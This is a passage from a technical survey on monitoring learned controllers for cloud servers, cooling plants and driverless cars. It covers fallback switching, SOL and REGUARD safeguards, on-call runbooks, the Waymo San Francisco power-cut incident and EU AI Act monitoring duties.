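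The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and also checks that the network is still sending new commands. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest command took 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, within the 4 milliseconds allowed. The fallback and the monitor run on a separate operating system with its own processor and memory, and only that system can move the motor. A crash on the network's side therefore can't stop the fallback from acting.

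When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, the fallback steadied it, and the network then took over again. The guarantee isn't complete, because Nesti and colleagues saved time by checking the current state instead of predicting the next one. In principle, a single bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery. They relied on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true recoverable region to prevent this, and it never happened in their tests. They also varied the parameters of their pendulum model by 5% and found no state inside the ellipsoid from which the fallback failed, though sampling can't prove that none exists.

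Engineers can rarely calculate a recoverable region for a cloud service. They can still monitor the service and switch to a baseline, but Zhao and colleagues warn that this arrangement lacks the proven guarantees of more formal designs. They recommend reporting how often the software intervenes, along with performance, violations and overhead. The intervention rate matters because a monitor that always uses the fallback allows no violations by the learned controller but also gets no benefit from it.

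### SOL, function by function

Microsoft's *SOL* is a framework for building such safeguards into agents, the small programs that manage a cloud server. When the researchers surveyed Azure, Microsoft's cloud, it had 77 kinds of agent. They judged that 35% of these could benefit from learning on their own server, though none did so at the time. Engineers can't fully test a model that learns this way before it starts making decisions, because it learns from workloads that nobody has seen in advance.

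SOL requires developers to write a set of functions, which it schedules and runs. One SOL agent learns when to overclock a processor, meaning run it above its normal speed. Overclocking speeds up some work but wastes power on work that is waiting for a disk.

| Function | What it does | In the overclocking agent |
|---|---|---|
| CollectData | reads measurements | reads processor counters every 100 milliseconds |
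| ValidateData | rejects impossible readings | checks that the instructions completed per second are within physical limits |
| CommitData | passes valid readings to the model | stores the reading |
| UpdateModel | trains the model | updates an RL policy every second |
| ModelPredict | produces a prediction with an expiry time | picks a speed for the next second |
| AssessModel | checks whether the model is accurate enough | checks whether overclocking has earned the expected reward over ten rounds |
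| DefaultPredict | supplies a safe substitute | picks normal speed |
| TakeAction | applies a prediction, or a safe action if none is fresh | sets the speed, or returns to normal after five seconds without a prediction |
| AssessPerformance | checks the effect on the server, whatever the model predicts | checks how much of the processor's time goes to useful work |
| Mitigate | limits harm if that check fails | returns all cores to normal speed |
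| CleanUp | stops the agent and restores the server | ends the program and returns all cores to normal speed |

The first seven functions run in one loop and the next three in another. The second loop, called the actuator, does little computing, so it can still act when a busy server leaves the model too little processor time. It never waits indefinitely for the model. If a prediction is late or has expired, the actuator takes the safe action.

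While a model fails its assessment, SOL replaces its predictions with the default but keeps training it, so the model can recover without affecting customers. The actuator's own check is the last safeguard, and the *SOL* paper calls it a lagging indicator because it often detects a problem only after harm has begun.

The engineers who run the servers can call CleanUp at any time, whether the agent is working, frozen or crashed, and calling it twice does no harm. They don't need to know anything about the model. This is especially useful in a large company, where different teams write the agents and the person who has to stop one may not be on the team that wrote it.

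Some checks need to allow for feedback. A second agent lends a customer's idle processor cores to other work and has to predict how many the customer will need in the next 25 milliseconds. If the customer uses every available core, the reading can't show how many more they needed. A model that learns from such readings will underestimate demand, and the agent will lend too many cores. Its ValidateData function therefore discards these readings, even though they are accurate.

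### What the fault injections found

The researchers injected faults into three agents on a single server and compared the results with and without the relevant safeguards:

| Agent | Fault or difficulty | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| overclocking | 5% of readings are impossible | 17% lower performance | no loss |
| overclocking | the model always picks the highest speed, for work limited by the disk | 268% more power | 18% more power |
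| overclocking | predictions stop for 30 seconds as the server becomes idle | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| core lending | readings hide the customer's true demand | up to 40% longer delay for the slowest 1% of requests | well under 10% longer |
| memory placement | the workload alternates between 150 seconds of activity and 80 of rest | SLO met 66% of the time | SLO met 90% of the time |

The third agent moves rarely used data to slower memory, and its SLO requires at least 80% of memory accesses to go to fast memory. Its results show why SOL has two layers of checks. The actuator's check alone corrected brief violations immediately, but when the model stayed inaccurate for several rounds, the check took minutes to restore the SLO. With the model's check added, the agent stopped using the bad predictions and avoided that violation.

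These effects are large, but the people who designed the safeguards also chose the faults, and a model that always picks the highest speed is easy to recognise as broken. The same model did no harm to a database that always benefits from overclocking, so the 268% figure applies to an unfavourable workload, not a typical one. Tests on one server also can't show what would happen if a faulty driver update made thousands of servers return their borrowed cores at once.

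The safeguards added little code to the core-lending agent, which had 1,900 lines originally and 1,990 in the SOL version with all of them. But Saxena and colleagues object that developers using SOL must still work out how to assess performance, which takes considerable effort. With their own guardrails, developers write only a short specification, and software generates the monitor from it.

Other researchers have tried to train controllers to avoid bad decisions. SIGOPS describes two systems from 2026, Canopy for network senders and Galileo for cloud services, that give the learning algorithm feedback from formal checks or mathematical models of the system. Saxena and colleagues point out that such models only approximate the real system, so operators still need to monitor the controller at run time.

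### Turning worst cases into rules

SOL's developers have to anticipate what might go wrong. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents REGUARD, which searches for failures before deployment and turns them into rules. The researchers tested it on Sage, which sets a network sender's rate; Pensieve, which chooses video quality; and Park, which assigns jobs to servers.

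A search for the lowest possible performance would mostly find network outages, in which every controller does badly. REGUARD instead looks for regret, the gap between what the learned controller achieved and what another controller achieved under the same conditions:

$$R(e) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} J(\pi';e) - J(\pi;e)$$

Here $e$ is a scenario, such as a sequence of changes in bandwidth, $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi$ is the learned controller and $\Pi$ is a set of reference methods, mostly established hand-written controllers. If the best reference scores 5 in an outage and the learned controller scores 4, the regret is 1. If the scores are instead 90 and 30, the regret is 60 and the failure was avoidable.

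A separate RL program proposes scenarios within limits that the operator sets, and its reward is the regret. The true avoidable loss may be larger than the search finds, because a worse scenario or a better controller may exist. In one scenario, where a fast link occasionally lost data, Sage slowed down so much that it sent 94% less than BBR, a hand-written controller. REGUARD found performance losses of 43% to 64% across the three learned controllers. For each controller, it found a larger loss than any rival search method did.

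REGUARD then compares the learned controller's actions with those of the reference that did better. In risky states it labels the learned controller's action as too aggressive or too cautious, and it turns recurring patterns into rules. Park, for example, had a habit of sending small jobs to slow servers. In the scenarios that REGUARD found, it sent 76% of all jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle at 98% of decisions. One of the resulting rules flags a decision as risky if four conditions hold:

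- the new job is small
- the slow server has a backlog
- a particular fast server would still be lightly loaded after taking the job
- the load is uneven across the servers

Other rules then steer the job towards fast servers. For Sage, a rule raises or lowers the proposed sending rate by a fixed step. If no rule applies, the learned controller's action goes through unchanged.

The first set of rules removed 79% to 85% of the performance gap. Hè and colleagues then searched for failures of the protected controllers, added those cases to the data and learned the rules again. After three rounds, the average gap the search could find for Sage fell from 63.8% to 3.8%, compared with 1.7% in normal conditions. Rules learned from REGUARD's scenarios also reduced the gaps in scenarios from other methods, which suggests that the rules correct general weaknesses.

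The rules also slightly improved performance under normal conditions, whereas retraining often made it worse. They run fast enough for Sage, which has 10 milliseconds for each decision and used 41% of that time without rules and 48% to 50% with them.

REGUARD can find only failures that at least one of its reference methods avoids. Its rules depend on the controller's current observations, so a false reading could trigger the wrong correction or none. The experiments measured performance in simulators and emulated networks, and there is no proof that the system stays recoverable under the rules. The rules are therefore better suited to services where mistakes cause delays than to machines that could injure people.

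The rules correct individual actions and leave the learned controller in charge. This is close to shielding, which *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes as preventing particular actions. A shield can keep most of the controller's benefits when the controller's mistakes are rare and recognisable, but switching away from the controller entirely is safer when the model or its inputs may be wrong in unknown ways.

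### Google's cooling safeguards in 2018

Google's cooling controller used both approaches. Gamble and Gao listed eight safeguards for it in August 2018. The software discarded low-confidence actions, and two separate layers checked the rest, one in the cloud and one at the data centre. The system monitored continuously for broken safety limits and kept the cloud software and the plant in constant communication. If the controller broke a limit, the system switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state to avoid sudden changes. Operators could override the controller at any time.

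Google also restricted the controller to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings as a result. The automatic switch happened only after the controller had broken a limit. Simplex requires an earlier switch unless the limits include a safety margin. Gamble and Gao did not report how often the switch happened, so their account describes how Google designed the safeguards but doesn't show how well they worked.

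### Switching back

In the original Simplex design, the fallback stays in control after it takes over. This is safe, but a single false alarm disables the learned controller until someone restores it. Returning control automatically can cause frequent switching. For example, if the software switches to the fallback at 24.5°C and back just below that temperature, the two controllers could alternate every few minutes and wear out the chillers.

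The pendulum's two thresholds, 1 and 0.1, prevent this kind of rapid switching. Phan and colleagues propose either using a similar safety distance or simulating the learned controller and returning control to it only if it would not trigger another switch within a set number of steps. They found that the exact distance or number of steps made little difference.

Even with two thresholds, the software can keep switching back and forth if the learned controller is still faulty. The fallback cools the room, the temperature returns to normal, and the software gives control back to the faulty controller. A wider gap between the thresholds only slows this cycle. The decision to switch back should therefore also depend on evidence about the learned controller. SOL, for example, keeps checking a model after it has stopped using the model's predictions. The software could also stay on the fallback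 after, say, two failures in a day and wait for an engineer.

Some systems retrain the controller while the fallback is in charge, and the result can depend heavily on which actions they use as training data. Phan and colleagues tested two methods on a simulated pendulum. The first replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and trained on the replacement. The second trained on the unrecoverable action itself, with a large penalty. They then ran each policy from 1,000 random starting points. Policies trained by the first method proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while those trained by the second never did. A controller retrained from a log that keeps only the corrected actions could therefore learn nothing about its mistakes.

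Automatic retraining also gives attackers an opening. Saxena and colleagues warn that a malicious program could deliberately trigger it again and again.

### Monitors that interact

Automatic responses can interfere with each other even if each works well alone, as hand-written policies already do. In an example from SIGOPS, one part of Linux saves memory by merging identical pages, while another is meant to keep data close to the processor that uses it. The first doesn't account for the second, so a merged page may end up far from a processor that uses it, which slows the system down.

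Learned controllers could cause similar trouble. For example, SOL's core-lending and overclocking agents might run on the same server. When the core-lending agent's safeguard returns borrowed cores to a customer, the customer's programs speed up. The overclocking agent might wrongly learn that its own last change in clock speed caused the improvement. *SOL* evaluated each agent separately, so it did not test for this.

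Engineers can give a single program the authority to settle conflicts by a fixed order of priority. They can also keep the agents' learning paused for a time after any automatic response, so that the agents don't learn from its effects as if their own actions had caused them.

### When the fallback is unsafe

A fallback may fail for the same reason as the learned controller. If both use a thermometer that reads two degrees low, the room stays too warm after the switch. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy is still vulnerable to such shared faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces the risk.

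The fallback may also be weaker than it was when engineers set the switching rule. In the cooling plant that loses one unit of capacity a week, the fallback starts with 50 units to spare, but by week 45 it has five. Cooling an overheated room by the same amount then takes about ten times as long, so a threshold that was safe in the first week may trigger the switch far too late. Engineers therefore need to test the fallback regularly and recalculate the threshold as the plant ages.

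Simple rules also have weaknesses. The simple autoscaling rule that Khilji and colleagues tested became unstable when measurements arrived late, so a monitor that detected the delay and switched to that rule would have made matters worse. The CleanUp function in SOL's memory agent moves data back to fast memory only until that memory is full.

Some designs layer several fallbacks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this as a way to make switching less conservative. In a server room, the first layer might be the old control rules, the second might run every fan at full speed, and the third might shut down some of the servers.

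### When the monitor itself fails

A crashed monitor raises no alarms, so the system appears healthy. The pendulum's software handles this problem for the network by treating a missing command as a fault. Engineers can do the same for the monitor by having it send a regular signal and having the software switch to the fallback if the signal stops.

It also matters that the fallback is separate from the learned controller. Sha requires that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. Nesti and colleagues use separate operating systems, which are meant to meet both conditions. SOL runs its two loops as separate threads within one program, so a slow model can't block the actuator, but a crash of the whole program would stop both loops. Someone or something outside the agent would then have to call CleanUp. SOL also relies on the server's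 clock to recognise expired predictions, so a wrong clock could let an old prediction through.

Operators can find some of these faults by testing the whole chain. For example, they could send the monitor a false high temperature at a quiet time, then check that the fallback takes over and that control returns to the learned controller afterwards.

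## Which on-call practices carry over from distributed systems?

Once software has made a system safe, a person has to decide what to repair and when to put the learned controller back in service. Companies that run large internet services have long made these decisions for ordinary software, and much of their practice also suits learned controllers. The practices that need the most change are those that assume an older version is still safe or that a small trial predicts the results of a large one.

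### Where runbooks come from

A runbook lists the steps that the person on call follows when a given alarm goes off. The term comes from mainframe computing, where operators kept written instructions for each job, or run. In the early 2000s, Google began hiring software engineers to operate its services and called the work site reliability engineering (SRE). SRE teams combine runbooks with numerical service targets, staged releases that they can reverse, failure drills, and a review after each serious failure.

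Google's records suggest that these practices are relevant to machine learning. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, studied almost 15 years of outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Most of the outages had more to do with running a system across many computers than with machine learning. According to *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), a set of Stanford course notes, 60 of the 96 outages had causes not directly related to machine learning, such as scheduling mistakes and wrongly joined data. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, gives a different breakdown of the same study, with 30% of causes inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. Machine learning accounts for a minority in both breakdowns.

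The study covers a single pipeline and probably undercounts quiet failures. It relied on reports engineers write after an outage, so it includes only problems that someone noticed. Underwood (2021), in *ML Outage Fable*, warns that model quality is hard to monitor and that many incidents are therefore first discovered in public. A cooling controller that wasted energy for a year might never appear in such records.

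### Error budgets

An error budget is the amount of failure that an SLO allows. Suppose an SLO requires 99.9% of temperature readings over 30 days to be within the limit. At one reading every five minutes, the budget is 0.1% of 8,640 readings, or about eight. A team can typically release changes while budget remains and must stop when it runs out. *Planning for Operations*, a textbook chapter, notes that stricter targets can cost more than they are worth. Raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example, cuts the permitted downtime from about nine hours a year to 52 minutes.

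A learned controller's error budget can remain untouched while a fault grows. The cooling plant that loses one unit of capacity a week uses none of its budget for 50 weeks, so its team could keep releasing new energy-saving models until the room overheats. A second objective, such as keeping control effort below 80%, would stop releases in week 38. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, similarly recommends objectives for problems that arise before users notice them, including incomplete data, stalled training and significant changes in model quality.

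Error budgets count every minute of failure equally. That works for slow search results, but an operator would want to keep failures like temperatures that damage servers or a blocked ambulance out of the budget.

### Alarms that demand an action

SRE teams try to interrupt someone only when that person needs to act. If most alarms require no action, people start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Drift monitors can easily cause it. The hourly monitor described earlier raised 1.4 alarms a day, of which 15% were correct. Ten rooms with such monitors would produce 14 alarms a day, about two of them correct. Investigating all 14 would take seven hours a day at 30 minutes each.

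Meta had this problem on a larger scale. *The Evolution of AIOps at Meta* (2023) reports that in 2021 its engineers could face dozens to hundreds of incidents in one on-call rotation, and that many went uninvestigated. Interviews with machine-learning engineers suggest that they have little time for false alarms. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) found that maintaining deployed models was also highly manual, contrary to the study's expectation that they would need less human supervision than models in development. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) reports that knowledge about these systems often goes undocumented, which makes each alarm harder for a newcomer to handle.

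Operators can reduce the load by matching the response to the signal:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| inputs have shifted, but effort and temperature are normal | record it for a weekly review |
| effort is rising slowly, with weeks of reserve left | open a repair task for working hours |
| fan speed is far from what the server load explains | call the engineer on duty |
| temperature is near its limit | let software switch to the fallback, then call the engineer |

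### A sample runbook

The following runbook covers the third of these signals, in a room with two thermometers, an airflow meter and a power meter for the servers. The controller acts every five minutes. Its target is 24°C, and the room must stay below 27°C. The thresholds are illustrative, and an operator would set real ones from records of healthy operation.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| alarm | for six readings in a row (30 minutes), fan speed has been more than 10 percentage points from the speed that a frozen reference model expects for the current server load |
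| who responds | the facilities engineer on call, within 15 minutes |
| what software does alone | it switches to the fallback if either thermometer reaches 24.5°C or the monitor stops sending its regular signal |
| authority | the engineer may switch to the fallback at any time without asking anyone |

The engineer works through these steps in order:

| Step | Check or action | Threshold | Response |
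|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read both thermometers | either is at 24.5°C or above | confirm that the fallback is running, or switch to it by hand |
| 2 | pause retraining and new releases | always | keep both paused until the incident closes |
| 3 | save the evidence listed below | always | finish this before repairing anything |
| 4 | compare the two thermometers | more than 1°C apart | switch to the fallback, make it use the warmer reading, and send a technician with a calibrated thermometer |
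| 5 | look for late or filled-in inputs | a reading is over 10 minutes old, or software filled in more than 5% of inputs | switch to the fallback and call the data team |
| 6 | compare the fan speeds the model sent with those the equipment applied | more than 5 percentage points apart | look for an override and call the building-controls team |
| 7 | compare airflow with fan speed | airflow is more than 10% below normal for that speed | start a spare cooling unit and have a technician inspect the filters |
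| 8 | run the previous model on the logged inputs | its fan speeds differ by more than 10 percentage points | switch to the fallback and call the model's developers |
| 9 | check the time | 30 minutes have passed without a cause | switch to the fallback and escalate |

Evidence to save:

- raw readings, model inputs, proposed and applied actions, and monitor scores, from seven days before the alarm until the incident closes
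- the current and previous models, with their configurations
- the release and maintenance logs
- the time and result of each step in the runbook

Escalation:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| nobody responds within 15 minutes | the alarm system calls a second engineer |
| nobody finds a cause within 30 minutes | the engineer calls the model's developers and the head of facilities |
| the room reaches 26°C under the fallback | the engineer calls the duty manager, who may move work elsewhere or shut down servers |
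| the alarm goes off in two rooms within an hour | the engineer switches every room that uses the same model to the fallback |

The learned controller may return when:

1. the engineer has repaired the cause and seen the signal return to normal or, if nobody found a cause, the signal has stayed normal for seven days
2. the data team has removed any faulty readings from the training data
3. the controller has run in shadow mode for 24 hours, with an average error of less than 0.5°C in its temperature predictions
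4. the engineer on call and one of the model's developers both agree

If several rooms were on the fallback, the controller returns to one of them for a day before it returns to the rest. If the alarm goes off again within a week, the room goes back to the fallback until a formal review. Three false alarms in a month also lead to a review of the threshold.

The steps check sensors and data before the model because ordinary faults are common and quick to rule out. *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* similarly attributes much of what looks like drift on a dashboard to internal errors, such as wrongly filled values or the wrong model version. In the earlier case of the fans that sped up to 80%, step 4 would find the faulty thermometer, step 7 the clogged filter and step 8 the bad release. A larger workload would not set off this alarm, because the expected fan speed already accounts for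 it.

Step 7 doesn't call for the fallback, because a different controller can't restore lost airflow. The runbook also has to name whom to call when a model performs poorly. Developers understand the model, but once it is stable, its quality problems often come from system faults, which reliability engineers know better. Underwood called the question of who should handle these quality problems "unsolved".

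### Automated runbooks at Meta

Written runbooks go out of date. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025) reports that on-call engineers at Meta relied on wiki pages that were often outdated or incomplete. The DrP system lets teams write runbooks as programs, called analyzers. When an alarm goes off, the matching analyzer queries the relevant data and usually posts its findings on the alarm's page within a few minutes. It can also call the analyzers of services that its own service depends on. More than 300 teams use DrP, which runs about 50,000 analyses a day.

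When an engineer proposes a change to an analyzer, DrP runs the new version on past cases and blocks the change if it causes errors. The same check would be useful for a cooling runbook, but by default DrP uses only the last 30 days of cases. An engineer who revised a cooling runbook in January would also need cases from the previous summer.

Some DrP programs also act on the findings. If an action fails partway, DrP retries it only if it doesn't change a system's state. The same caution applies to a cooling controller, where repeating a command to set the target to 23°C is harmless but repeating a command to lower it by 1°C could lower it twice.

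Over more than a year, Meta resolved incidents 20% faster on average when engineers used DrP. The comparison wasn't randomised, and teams may have written analyzers mainly for problems they already understood. Somani and colleagues also compared eight teams' average resolution times before and after the teams adopted DrP. For six teams, the average fell by 58% to 84%. The paper reports a 56% reduction for the seventh, but that team's average fell from 44.3 hours to 28.4, a reduction of only 36%. The eighth team's average fell by about 7%, although it had 12 analyzers. The last two results contradict the paper's claim that teams with at least ten analyzers achieved reductions of 50% to 80%.

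Meta's engineers still check the findings. Meta warned that relying on automation alone could produce false positives and miss critical problems.

### Staged release

In a staged release, or canary release, engineers first give a new version to a small share of users or machines and extend it if nothing goes wrong. Code and configuration changes were behind more than half of Meta's worst incidents in 2022. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which draws on experience at Google, attributes many machine-learning outages there to new models that were worse than the old ones or had an incompatible format. It recommends testing each new model on a "golden set" of queries with expected answers written by people. For a controller, engineers could use logged situations with a range of acceptable actions for each.

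Closed loops make canary releases less reliable, because the rest of the system can compensate for the part being tested. Suppose a room has 11 equal cooling units and a new model runs its fans 20% too slowly. If engineers try the model on one unit, the other ten can make up the lost airflow by running 2% faster. The temperature stays on target, and the new model appears to save energy. If they then install it on all 11 units, the room loses a fifth of its airflow. The trial should therefore also measure fan speed in the units that still use the old model, and engineers should test the new model in a whole room before using it in a whole building.

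A canary release tests a controller only under the conditions that occur during the release. A web service may receive most kinds of request within a day, but a week of mild weather won't test how a cooling controller handles a heatwave. Simulated tests can cover some of the missing conditions, and operators can keep tighter limits on the controller until it has run through a summer.

### Rollback and retraining

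After bad model releases at Google, engineers developed and practised procedures for rollback, which means restoring the previous version. This let them deal with later cases within an hour and stay within their SLOs. But in one outage, new models depended on features that the older production software lacked, which probably slowed the rollback. O'Reilly therefore recommends automatic compatibility checks for rollbacks as well as releases. For example, a cooling model that takes 80 readings would fail such a check if the plant now sends 84.

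A compatible model can still be wrong if the world has changed since its training. For example, BCOOLER's chiller setting of 47°F was right only while the chiller's sensor read 2°F too high. If a technician corrected the sensor, and a newer model learned to use 45°F but then developed another problem, rolling back would restore the 47°F setting and make the supply water 2°F too warm.

Choosing how far back to go is also difficult. If engineers retrain a model every day, yesterday's version is up to date but may have learned from the same bad data. Last month's version may predate the fault, but it also predates any repairs made since then. Before restoring an old model, engineers can test its predictions on readings from the past few days. Switching to the fallback is often a better first step because its rules do not depend on recent training data, though it still needs correct sensors and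 working equipment.

Retraining can make an alarm stop without fixing anything. If a chiller has lost capacity, a model retrained on data from the weakened chiller predicts its behaviour accurately again, so an alarm based on prediction errors stops. An engineer might then close the incident while the plant still has less reserve capacity. The sample runbook therefore pauses retraining in step 2 and compares fan speed with a frozen model's predictions.

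### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Driverless taxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed the answers.

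Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's utilities regulator, and the city's transport agency added its own records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | the first signal failures appear |
| 14:20 | firefighters arriving at the burning substation that caused the power cut find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
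| about 17:00 | requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers take longer |
| 17:28 | city staff first call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00–20:00 | reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted under state rules as needing outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in some later accounts, including one by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026), appears to count stops as cars.

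Requests for human help were a bottleneck, according to Waymo, but they don't explain every stoppage. The car that blocked the firefighters did so more than two and a half hours before requests surged. Waymo also attributes some of the 1,593 stops to other causes, such as congestion. It did not state how many requests the cars sent, how long they waited or how many remote workers were on duty, so the share of stops due to the backlog is unknown. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, but according to SFCTA's summary of the same hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio.

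The emergency hotline was a second bottleneck. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

Smaller outages might not have revealed the problem because the remote workers could keep up with the extra requests. Suppose the workers can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. A large outage adds 20, for a total of 30, so the queue grows by 10 a minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait five minutes. An outage a quarter of that size adds only five requests a minute, so no queue builds up. These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits Waymo's account that the confirmation procedure, introduced when its service was new, had worked during smaller outages.

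Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable fallback for one uncertain car, but many cars waiting at once block the streets for everyone else, including the crews who come to move them.

McGlohon recommends three measures against backlogs in data pipelines: refuse new work, put urgent work first, and keep enough spare capacity to recover. Waymo's response that evening and its later changes roughly match these. Waymo suspended rides, which stopped new work from arriving, but reports to the city peaked only afterwards, so the suspension came too late to prevent the worst of the disruption. Waymo has since introduced a system for prioritizing urgent problems and improved its staffing for large incidents. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. A Waymo director says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power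 outage* (2026) that cars at dark traffic lights no longer need to send requests during a regionwide outage.

Waymo also added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. That alarm may go off only just before the queue grows. The first signals failed about five hours before the surge, so counting dark signals across the city could have given more warning. However, nobody knew at noon how far the outage would spread.

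An alarm about dark signals doesn't cover other emergencies. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations (ABC7 News, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November 2026, the company paused its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). An alarm on the number of cars stopped for more than two minutes would respond to all of these events, whatever the cause.

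### Drills and blameless reviews

A drill might have exposed the weakness of the hotline. An earlier warning came on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. The city now wants driverless-car companies to test their emergency plans in joint exercises and to update the plans as their fleets grow.

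Drills for a learned controller need similar attention to scale. Switching one room to its fallback on a cool night tests the software, but not whether the cooling plant could cope if every room switched at once on a hot afternoon. Engineers can test several rooms together and simulate conditions that would be too dangerous to create. They should also keep drill data out of the controller's training, or the controller may learn from deliberate faults.

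After a serious failure, SRE teams hold a blameless review. They assume that people acted reasonably on what they knew and look for changes that would prevent a repeat, because engineers who expect punishment may hide useful facts. For a learned controller, "the model made a bad decision" is as unhelpful a finding as "the operator made a mistake". A useful review would also establish why the model passed its release tests, why no monitor caught the decision, and why the fallback didn't limit the harm.

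## What monitoring do laws and standards already require?

Legal requirements to monitor a learned controller depend mainly on what the controller could harm. Makers of driverless cars, medical devices and aircraft must already report dangerous events to regulators. The European Union's AI Act will add broader monitoring duties from December 2027, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Most of the controllers described so far, which manage cooling and computing, will probably fall outside that class. Binding rules mostly require companies to watch for harm. They rarely mention drift, and none of the rules described below requires a controller to be diagnosable.

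### Logs, monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds a controller for its own plant is both. For a high-risk system, the main monitoring duties are:

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | provider | build the system so that it automatically records events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
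| 19 and 26 | provider and deployer | keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| 26 | deployer | monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |
| 72 | provider | collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |
| 73 | provider | report serious incidents to the national authority |

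The provider must plan its monitoring before release, because the plan is part of the technical documentation due by then. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone has died, or within two days if it disrupted critical infrastructure.

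Six months of logs may be too short for slow faults. In the cooling plant that loses one unit of capacity a week, an alarm set at 80% effort goes off after 37.5 weeks. By then, an operator who kept only the legal minimum would have deleted the first 11 weeks of readings, including those from when the plant was healthy. An engineer also couldn't compare this July's readings with last July's.

Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. An engineer who wanted to retrain a model to test a theory about the failure would have to tell them first. But the rule covers only investigations, so it may not stop a scheduled overnight retraining from replacing the model that failed.

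### What the 2026 amendment changed

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. By October 2026, only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

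The amendment did not change the date for Articles 72 and 73, so formally they have applied since August 2026. They have little practical effect yet, because they cover only high-risk systems and the amendment postponed the rules that define those systems. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, which gives providers of Annex III systems three months to use it before the postponed rules apply to them.

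Systems already in service on the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. New units of an existing model share the exemption. It is unclear whether a controller like BCOOLER, which engineers retrained every day, would stay exempt, because retraining can change what a controller does but arguably not its design.

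### Which controllers count as high-risk

A controller can be high-risk because it is used in critical infrastructure or because it is part of a regulated product. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarizes the three conditions that the Commission's draft guidelines set for infrastructure. The controller must be a safety component. It must help run road traffic, essential digital infrastructure, or a supply of electricity, gas, water or heat. The organization using it must also have been designated a "critical entity" by a government, so identical controllers at two companies can have different legal status.

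The table below assumes the operator is a critical entity. The traffic-light, fire-alarm, demand-forecast and network examples come from the European Commission, and the other two are inferences from its reasoning.

| System | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a model that adjusts traffic lights | high-risk | it directly affects road safety |
| a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre | high-risk | it has a direct safety function |
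| a forecaster of electricity demand, for optimizing a grid | not high-risk | other systems handle the core safety functions |
| a program that optimizes a communications network | not high-risk | it improves service |
| a data-centre cooling controller | uncertain, probably not high-risk | it saves energy, but its failure could damage servers |
| a program that sets server clock speeds | not high-risk | it improves performance |

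Cooling is a borderline case because of how the amendment defines a safety component. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimization is exempt, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition also mentions danger to property, which could include overheated servers, but the exception to the exemption doesn't. The draft guidelines don't settle the question because they came out in May 2026, two months before the amendment.

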